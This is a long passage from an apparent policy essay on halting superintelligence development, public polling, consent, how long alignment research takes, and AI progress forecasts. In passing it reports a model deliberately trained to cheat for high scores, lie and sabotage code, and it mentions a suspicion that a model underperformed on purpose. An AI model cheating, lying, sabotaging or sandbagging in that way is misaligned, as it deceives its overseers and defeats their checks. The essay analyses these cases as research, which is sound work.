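MIRI's position on genetic engineering is also awkward. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, Greenberg (2026) interviewed MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who cited the taboo on altering human embryos as evidence that scientists can leave a technology alone without a police state. He said that tens of thousands of people could do such work, and that anyone caught doing it loses funding and colleagues. Yet the supplement's reading list gives most of its space to changing or selecting the genes of future children. Simple embryo selection doesn't break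 the taboo, but the methods that promise large gains would probably provoke similar objections.

Smarter people might also build superintelligence sooner. tsvibt (2025) partly answers this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* by arguing that more intelligent humans would create more abundance themselves and so have less reason to want AGI for it. This could be true of the public but not of every gifted programmer. The supplement's requirement that governments shut down the race first is a better answer, since enhancement is much more dangerous without a halt.

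### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists have reached a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The institute's earlier open letter, from March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months. The statement gives no length of time and doesn't mention a treaty or limits on computing power.

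The institute released it in October 2025 with a mixed list of supporters. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 other signatories at the launch. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 people who signed a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

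These people don't all want the same thing. Bengio spoke of what researchers must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which is a Promethean aim. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". Russell said the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording lets all of them sign, because people who never want superintelligence can expect that the conditions won't be met. Such a broad coalition is useful for starting a halt, but its members would probably disagree about whether to end it.

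### What the polls show

The institute published a poll alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Hardin, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and Fortune reported the figure in much the same way. But Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that this 64% includes the 30% who think nobody should ever develop it, so only about 34% take the conditional view. Another 16% were content with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible, and the firm classed 16% as ambiguous.

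Tegmark announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That is also a stretch, because he seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who want it built as quickly as possible, including the roughly 11% who would let companies develop it in the ordinary way.

The survey's questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving their overall view, respondents read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and they rated lists of benefits and risks. Ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it for 58%, and possible extinction was a good reason not to for 66%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% support slow, heavily regulated development and 64% support an immediate pause until developers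 prove the technology safe. In Bryson Gillette's rankings, regulating AI like ordinary software came ahead of the pause. More than a quarter of respondents must therefore have supported both the pause and regulating AI like software, although most software is sold without proof of safety.

Two polls published in 2026 are consistent with a worried public, but both asked about AI in general, so they don't settle what people want done about superintelligence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that people saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in 2022. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that trust in AI was low and that Americans were more concerned than excited. So there is good evidence that few Americans want a race, but much weaker evidence that most of them share the Statement's position.

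### What would count as safe enough

The two proposals would end a halt on different terms:

| | MIRI's agreement | The Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | Consensus that alignment methods work, and a record of solved problems over several years | Broad scientific consensus |
| Public support | Not on the list | Strong public buy-in |
| Other conditions | Controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project; perhaps also measures on unemployment and concentrated power | None |
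| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Not specified |

MIRI's entries are suggestions, since Scher and colleagues leave the details open. They expect the halt to last "potentially decades".

MIRI's arguments make its safety condition hard to meet. If success with weak systems is poor evidence about a superintelligence, several years of such success won't establish much. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme could tell a real solution from a fatal one, because too few people have the necessary judgement. A consensus among the same experts would then be weak evidence, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter experts. The most convincing evidence would be a theory that correctly predicted the behaviour of each in a series of increasingly powerful systems, but the agreement stops people from training stronger systems. It allows exceptions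 for narrow safety work, and negotiators would have to make those exceptions fairly broad if they wanted the halt to end.

The Statement's "consensus" has a different problem, which is that the Statement doesn't define who counts as a scientist. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. That number deserves little weight, because the subsample must have been small and the same respondents' favourite policy was heavy regulation. But it does show why a panel should include people with no stake in the industry. The panel would also need a specific question to answer, because experts might agree that the risk is under 10% without agreeing that it is low enough.

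In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested limiting the risk to less than 0.001% a century, or one chance in 100,000. This is far stricter than the timing models imply. If safety work cut a 50% risk by 20% a year, reaching that limit would take about 48 years. In the earlier impersonal example, humanity launched after 21 years at a risk of 0.45%. Waiting another 27 years would remove nearly all of that risk, but other threats to humanity, at 0.1% a year, would add about 2.7%. With safety progress at that rate, the strict limit is the best choice only if those other threats total about 0.02% a century.

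A defender could reply that limits exist to protect people from risks that others impose on them, whether or not the expected benefits outweigh those risks. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a catastrophe with a 10% probability and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong argument against launching at a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that 0.001% is a better limit than 0.1%.

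And nobody could certify that a system met the limit of one in 100,000. To show by testing alone that a failure rate is below that, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A mathematical argument for safety would have to be almost certain to be free of serious error. If the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk is at least 0.1%, a hundred times the limit, whatever its conclusion. Russell might reply that a builder who can't show that a system is safe shouldn't build it. That is reasonable while the evidence is poor, but if no possible evidence would be enough, supporters should admit that they want a permanent ban.

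### Whose consent

In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom insists that people must give informed consent before anyone takes a risk on their behalf with superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he might find excessive, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

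Haggstrom's condition goes further than the Statement, which doesn't say which public has to agree. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even unanimous support in the United States would fall far short of meeting it. Informed consent also requires more than public enthusiasm, because voters would need to know the odds, as patients do before agreeing to an operation. The three standards therefore depend on one another. Experts have to estimate the risk, the public has to decide whether to accept it, and a numerical limit can record that decision.

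The American poll gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to win a majority. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who hold the conditional view might support building it. Together with the 16% already in favour, they would make up half of the public. If everyone in the ambiguous group joined them, support would reach 66%. Most of the remaining opponents would be people who never want superintelligence, and persuading them would take more than safety research.

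Majority consent is a compromise, because some people haven't consented. If most patients on a ward vote for an operation, the surgeon still can't operate on those who voted against it. Democracies do impose risks on minorities, such as by building power stations near them, but these risks are small and those affected can usually move away. A majority vote is therefore much more convincing as permission for a launch with a 0.1% risk than for one with a 10% risk.

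### When a temporary ban becomes permanent

Conditions that are hard to meet can prolong a halt after the reason for it has gone. Under MIRI's agreement, any fundamental change needs the consensus of an executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. The book's earlier draft has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority, which would give a single country less power to block a decision.

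Every extra condition for lifting a halt makes it less likely that the halt will end. If a treaty set five conditions, and each independently had a 70% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be 17%. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. Those are real problems, but humanity has never solved either, and a Promethean should be reluctant to delay superintelligence until it does.

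Bourgon is aware of the danger. When Greenberg pointed out that governments had drastically slowed nuclear power, Bourgon agreed and called it a tragedy that people gave up a huge benefit because the public account of the risks had become so inaccurate. Bostrom's 2003 case for putting safety first doesn't support a permanent ban either.

MIRI's agreement provides for a review conference every three years, where countries could at least argue for ending the halt. The negotiators could also make the halt expire unless its members renew it, say every ten years, after an independent report on the state of safety research. But a quarrel over something else could then let the halt lapse too soon, which could destroy humanity's future, whereas ending it too late would lose lives and time. Someone who counts future generations should therefore want renewal to be fairly easy, with a written list of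 safety tests so that opponents of superintelligence can't keep inventing new ones. The halt may also end without anyone having planned it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### The people who cannot wait

A majority that votes to wait also decides for people who will die in the meantime. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, but nobody has asked them whether they want to wait either. An 80-year-old woman with a failing heart might gladly accept a 20% risk rather than wait.

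She can accept the risk for herself, as she could with an operation, but a launch would impose the same risk on her neighbours and their children. If they refuse, they aren't denying her a treatment that she could take alone. This reply gets weaker as the risk falls. If experts agreed that a launch carried a 0.45% risk, and the majority insisted on waiting until it fell to 0.001%, she would lose her chance so that everyone else could be slightly safer.

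Most old people may not take her side. In Bostrom's model, the less time people have left, the sooner they should want a launch. But in Bryson Gillette's poll, those who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older (45% were 55 or over), while those in favour tended to be young. The poll doesn't show why. Older people may care about their grandchildren, doubt that they would ever see the benefits, or distrust the technology. This weakens any claim to speak for the old as a group, but the woman who would take the risk still has a claim of her own. Anyone who asks her to wait for decades should also be willing to pay for research on ageing and for brain preservation, because under a long halt those are her only real chances of a much longer life.

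## Why human safety research needs time

Asking people to wait decades for superintelligence makes sense only if safety researchers can do something in those years that they couldn't do sooner with more money. The timing models assume this, and in most of them the risk falls by some share each year regardless of the budget. The best defence of this assumption is that some research is serial, meaning that each result depends on the one before, so hiring more people can't make up for having fewer years. If much of alignment is like that, slower AI progress would lower the risk even if safety spending didn't rise.

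### What hiring can and cannot do

Suppose a research programme would take *T*₁ years with its present staff, and that a share *s* of the work is serial. The rest is parallel, meaning that people can divide it up and do the pieces at the same time. With *N* times the staff, the programme takes

*T* = *T*₁ × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors. A twenty-year programme in which 40% of the work must be done in sequence takes 11 years with four times the staff. Doubling that larger staff saves only another year and a half, and no number of people can finish in less than eight years.

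If superintelligence were nine years away, this programme would need twelve times its present staff to finish first. With ten years it would need six times its present staff, and with twelve years three times. One year of delay can therefore help as much as doubling a workforce that is already very large. If superintelligence were seven years away, no amount of hiring would be enough.

The 40% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The formula also overestimates how much hiring helps, because it leaves out the time researchers take from their own work to teach newcomers. But hiring can also help more than the formula predicts, because several teams can try different ideas for the same serial step, which is finished as soon as one team succeeds.

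The field is small enough that hiring would still help a great deal. In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research and about 500 on policy, advocacy and similar jobs, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical staff has grown about 21% a year since 2010. These counts leave out many people, especially academics who do safety research without calling it that.

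Interest in safety research is growing faster than employment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had 460 applicants for the summer of 2023 and more than 1,220 a year later. It attributes the slower growth in jobs to a lack of funding, and suggests that the field could grow by 50% a year, as some technology start-ups do. But after five years of growth at that rate, at least 87% of the field's members would have joined within that period, compared with 60% at the present rate. Money can't quickly provide experience either, because it takes years to acquire.

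### How much of the work is left

There is no consensus about how difficult alignment is, as *How difficult is AI Alignment?* notes, so any estimate of the remaining work is a guess. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, gives one such estimate and explains its method. It starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) to "impossible". The author asked AI models for rough estimates of the person-years spent on each of the middle three, and on AI safety since 2001.

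| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P vs NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

He then asked how far the two finished projects had got after as much work as AI safety has had, using 10,000 person-years as a middle value. Steam engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American engineers had test-fired most of their captured German V-2s and were starting to design a better version. He thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at that stage and more advanced than rocketry was, so he expects the total work needed to fall somewhere between the two. His "gut feeling" is that about 10% of the work is done, or perhaps 20% leaving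 out the routine part, and he is fairly sure it isn't 40%.

If the work is 10% done and the field keeps growing by 20% a year, he calculates that it will be about 25% done in five years. Growth of 50% a year would raise that to about 40%. Carrying his assumptions further gives these results:

| Yearly growth of the field | Done after 5 years | Done after 10 years | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
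| None | 19% | 28% | 49 years |
| 20% | 25% | 62% | 13 years |
| 50% | 40% | all of it | 7.5 years |

At the present growth rate, the field would do more than twice as much work in the second five years as in the first five, because more people would be working. A delay therefore helps a growing field more than one of fixed size. Five extra years at 20% growth would also complete more of the work (62%) than raising growth to 50% without any extra time (40%).

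All of this depends on the 10% figure, which isn't derived from the person-years. If 3,600 person-years were 20% of the job, the whole job would take 18,000, but if 27,000 were 10%, it would take 270,000, fifteen times as many. The AI models also gave different estimates of how much safety work people had done. One from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700. The author couldn't find out why, and in a footnote he considers whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. The high estimates look doubtful. If the field had always grown by 20% a year, 27,000 person-years would imply nearly 5,000 people at work today, over four times the number in the 2025 count. The middle value of 10,000 implies about 1,800, which is believable once academics are included.

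The comparisons are also uneven. The steam figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry. About two thirds of the steam total is boiler inspection, and inspectors could learn from boilers that had exploded. A commenter on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that better tools and faster communication let a researcher get more done in a year now than in the nineteenth century. The author replied that his 10% rests mostly on progress in the last five years, when researchers already had those advantages. That answers the objection to the 10%, but not the objection to the comparison with steam engines.

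P vs NP raises a bigger problem for the method. The author guesses that solving it will take between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years, about the same as steam engine safety, but governments couldn't have it solved by spending as they did on Apollo, because the work is so abstract that very few people can do it. He thinks alignment is like this only if most current safety work won't help with superintelligence and success requires some obscure idea that hardly anyone is working on. He doubts both. Safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and patching holes until the result is good enough. But he allows that alignment might need a new body of theory first, as air safety needed aerodynamics. In that case the table above is useless, because it treats all person-years as interchangeable. The post provides decent evidence that the work is far from finished but little basis for predicting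 when it will be.

### One programme that needs years

A single researcher's career shows more clearly than field-wide totals that some safety work has to be done in sequence. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would not develop into AI that transforms the world. He still expected such AI to arrive eventually, perhaps built more like a brain. He thought humanity was badly unprepared for it but making "slow but steady progress" toward being ready, so he much preferred that it arrive later.

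Byrnes works on what to put in such a system's reward function, the code that scores what the system does and so shapes what it comes to want. He explains in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* that the wrong code there would make an AI callously indifferent to people, and that nobody knows what the right code is. Human brains evidently contain something that makes most people care about others, so he tried to find out how it works. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he describes "huge progress (years in the making)" on drives such as compassion and the wish to follow norms. He could start applying the neuroscience to alignment only after that, and he found this stage much slower.

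Ten more researchers in 2020 could not have applied a theory that didn't exist yet, but they might have found it sooner, so some of the delay may come from having so few people on the problem. His account also shows that some years are more productive than others, though it is only one man's description of his own work. When a reader asked in 2023 how he could tell that the field was progressing, he relied partly on a strong sense that he was learning something every year. He also guessed that young people entering AI were less likely to mock the risk than the older people retiring from it. If he is right, some of the change in attitudes has to wait for the older generation to retire, and more funding can't speed that up.

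In the same discussion, Byrnes asked why nobody had published belief propagation, a method for reasoning from uncertain evidence, in 1962, twenty years before Judea Pearl did. A reader answered that few people would have worked on it before they had computers to run it on. Byrnes wasn't convinced, since computers of the 1960s could have handled it. If he was right, the idea took another twenty years even though the hardware was good enough. Under either explanation, a funder in 1962 would have had trouble speeding up the discovery by spending more money.

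### Would the extra years be wasted?

The case against waiting is that researchers can't do the most important work until they have the systems they are worried about. The field's history gives this some support. Until about 2022, much alignment research concerned abstract AI systems that learn by trial and error. One fear was that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down as a score for the machine to maximise. Language models then learned a great deal about human values from reading, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* lists this fear among several that no longer apply to them. The paper also stresses that knowing what people value is not the same as caring about it. If someone in 2010 had delayed language models by ten years, researchers would have had ten more years to work on a somewhat different problem.

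Newer work depends heavily on capable models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that it had deliberately trained badly. The model single-mindedly pursued high scores by cheating, and would lie and sabotage code to keep doing so. Researchers could not have studied this in a system too simple to lie, but the model they used was well below superintelligence. The post argues that trying to deceive people takes less than human intelligence and only reliably succeeding takes more, so researchers can learn about such attempts while they are still safe.

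How far those lessons carry over is one of the main disputes among alignment researchers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, Evan Hubinger argues that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that the difficult part is still ahead. A commenter on the post disagreed that today's systems provide little evidence about that part, because they have already shown that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. That is true of the systems built so far, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can make long-term plans and has reason to hide them.

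If some of the research can't begin until a particular kind of system exists, it matters when the extra years come. Suppose AGI is ten years away and superintelligence twelve, and four years of serial work can begin only once AGI exists. The work will finish two years too late. Delaying both by five years doesn't help, because the gap between them is still two years. Adding two years between AGI and superintelligence would be enough, and so would halving the speed of AI progress throughout, which would put AGI twenty years away and superintelligence twenty-four. Steady slow progress therefore has an advantage over an early freeze, because researchers keep getting better systems to study and have longer with each.

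Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today favours a late pause for a similar reason, since he expects safety to improve fastest once the system exists, and AIs may be doing much of the research by then. But the example also shows why the earlier years matter. If researchers reach AGI with eight years of serial work left instead of four, pausing for two extra years won't be enough. Byrnes could spend a decade on the neuroscience of compassion without access to AGI, and AGI's arrival would be a bad time to start.

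### Can safety measures make things worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object that safety measures may do harm because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from higher up and might die instead of breaking a few bones. They suspect that AI safety measures likewise delay an inevitable failure and make it worse.

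Their argument has four premises:

- A serious AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't take such measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle rather than advice, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

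Whether a serious failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of one were 1% every year for ever, failure would be certain in the end. But if the chance started at 1% and fell by a fifth each year, the chance of never having a failure would be about 95%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve like that. They argue that every precaution depends on fallible people, such as programmers, regulators or whoever has to cut the power, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the exact centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Using AI to improve safety wouldn't remove the problem, because even a brief period in which the danger got ahead of the precautions could be fatal.

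These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't make an early disaster preferable. At a remaining risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average. Almost anyone would take that over a disaster now. The philosophers call it a gamble to count on AI's benefits outweighing an eventual catastrophe, because powerful AI could make lives horrible as well as long. They are right that the benefits are speculative, but for the later disaster to be preferable, most of those 10,000 years would only need to be as good as the present.

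The argument also considers only the first failure, though others may follow. The philosophers give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times worse, but saving it is still obviously right. They accept this but point out that later AI disasters aren't certain, and that a small disaster might make people careful enough to avoid a large one. A good safety record might instead attract money and make a large disaster happen sooner.

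The argument depends on what people would do after a small disaster. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20%, and that a failure that killed 10,000 people would frighten governments into reducing it to 15%. Safety work that prevented the small failure but reduced the risk of extinction only to 18% would then do more harm than good. If it reduced the risk to 10%, it would be clearly worthwhile. The argument is therefore a fair criticism of patches that hide small faults and let a company carry on as before. It is a much weaker criticism of research into why systems go wrong, because developers can learn from that research when to stop.

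Precautions that limit the damage are even harder to fit into the argument. The philosophers say that these measures face the same human limits and can delay some failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because a falling climber can grab them, even if they also let her climb higher.

A Promethean who accepted the first premise would have to give up building superintelligence, not just safety research. If superintelligence is certain to fail catastrophically, nobody can make it safe, and she supports building it only if it can be made safe. Development can be stopped, just as the climber can come down. The philosophers list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support, so the argument fits better with halting development than with continuing it without safety research.

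### Slowing AI or speeding up safety

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, raises a more practical worry about making AI more capable. Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether it acts for itself or for someone else. A perfectly obedient system could do terrible things for a dictator, or for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that used sarin gas in the 1990s. In the text of a talk on why experts disagree about the risk, Nielsen concludes that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to them.

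Safety research can bring superintelligence closer. Hardly anyone wants to pay for a chatbot that flatters them or cheats at its tasks, so a researcher who corrects those faults also improves the product. Suppose a safety project removes a tenth of the remaining risk but brings superintelligence six months closer. If safety work would otherwise have cut the risk by 20% a year, six more months of it would have removed slightly more risk than the project did. If it would have cut the risk by only 5% a year, the project is well worth doing. Safety researchers therefore need to take more care not to speed up AI when extra time would reduce the risk more.

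Bostrom's policy of differential technological development is meant to address this by making protective inventions arrive before dangerous ones, which may be possible even if nobody can stop the dangerous ones. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which would affect the world very differently if countries built it before, rather than after, deploying large numbers of nuclear missiles. For AI, the protective inventions might include ways to inspect a model's goals, controls on the equipment that makes DNA, and screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. DNA screening doesn't make AI more powerful, and it would help even if someone stripped the safeguards from a model. This matters because, as Nielsen reports, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous pathogens.

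Nielsen says that society has usually made new technologies safe as problems appeared, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He doubts it will last, because AI could shorten the time between discovering a danger and someone using it. Some inventions may also be so destructive and so hard to defend against that the only protection is never to develop them. He has the same worry about making humans smarter, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use a halt, because smarter people could also discover such inventions.

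The policy is difficult to apply because people often can't tell whether an invention will mainly help safety or speed up AI. Some members of the research group EleutherAI knew early on that language models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. They chose not to publicise it, to avoid speeding up AI. But the written reasoning later gave safety researchers a way to monitor what a model was planning, so keeping quiet also delayed a safety tool. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reaches no conclusion on whether this left more or less time to solve alignment.

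Slowing AI avoids some of this sorting, because it gives every kind of safety work more time, including DNA screening and Byrnes's neuroscience. But it requires the cooperation of the people building AI, whereas a foundation can hire safety researchers on its own. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate internationally and people invested heavily in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". His estimate combines both measures, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. In the table above, though, faster hiring still leaves the work less than half done after five years, and finishing it takes another two and a half.

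## The hope that progress stays slow, checked against the record

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that human researchers would need seven and a half years to finish their work on alignment, even if their field grew by half every year. Many Prometheans hope that slow AI progress will give researchers that long. "Slow" can mean that superintelligence arrives late, that takeoff is gradual, or that AI spreads slowly into use. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

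### Who hopes for what

Late arrival of AGI would help safety researchers most, because it would give every kind of safety work more time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

People who hope for a gradual takeoff may still expect AGI soon. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. The economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that to many at his company, the safest combination seemed to be AGI that arrives soon and takes off slowly. A slow takeoff would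 give researchers time to learn from each system before the next arrived.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread slowly. They compare it to electricity, which brought factory owners little gain until they redesigned their factories to suit electric motors, a process that took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to adopt AI at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, because intelligence alone doesn't give a system power over the world. Slow adoption would let companies and regulators find faults while few people depend on the technology. But it gives alignment researchers more time only if laboratories also develop AI more slowly.

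### How soon superintelligence might arrive

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the most widely cited measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means how long a skilled human takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

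chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*n*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *n* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *n* is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the model completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it completes tasks 99% of the time only if they take a human less than ten minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models. The doubling times in the last column follow from those estimates.

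| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

These numbers suggest acceleration, but the last one is very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a difference of almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, at 16 hours or more. For several months, the best-known chart of AI progress could not show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

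Task length may also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems than two-minute ones, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because AI systems passed through the easy range between GPT-4 and o1, then improved faster where progress was harder. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is only five hours, horizons doubled every 4.8 months after o1, compared with every 6.3 months before it.

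A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on them. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real ones. Each is self-contained, a computer can score it, and someone new to the project could do it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems perform far worse inside the AI companies than on benchmarks. He calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a thirtieth to a fortieth of the length the benchmarks imply.

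A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay superintelligence by only about twenty months if real-world horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark ones do. Naam's case therefore also depends on real-world horizons growing more slowly, and he argues that they do. The upper half of the table below gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that can test this claim. The lower half comes from fitting METR's curve to those figures.

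| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on the benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones it was fitted to. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the pattern helps explain why people looking at the same company disagree. Agents now succeed at long tasks much more often, but people still can't leave them to do a long chain of work unsupervised. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish ten steps in a row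 only 11% of the time.

Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential growth continued on some of these tasks, but that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

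Such weaknesses can shrink within months, as one did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Humans can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and a puzzle score can't show how close AGI is. But the near-zero score in March was clearly poor evidence that AGI was far away.

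Forecasters disagree by decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027, while FRI's median expert doesn't expect even AGI until 2050. Part of the gap comes from definitions. FRI counts a system as AGI only when it outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and a system could take over AI research well before it met that standard. But this can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years, and FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The original *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, overestimated progress. By Naam's calculation, it overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI could handle.

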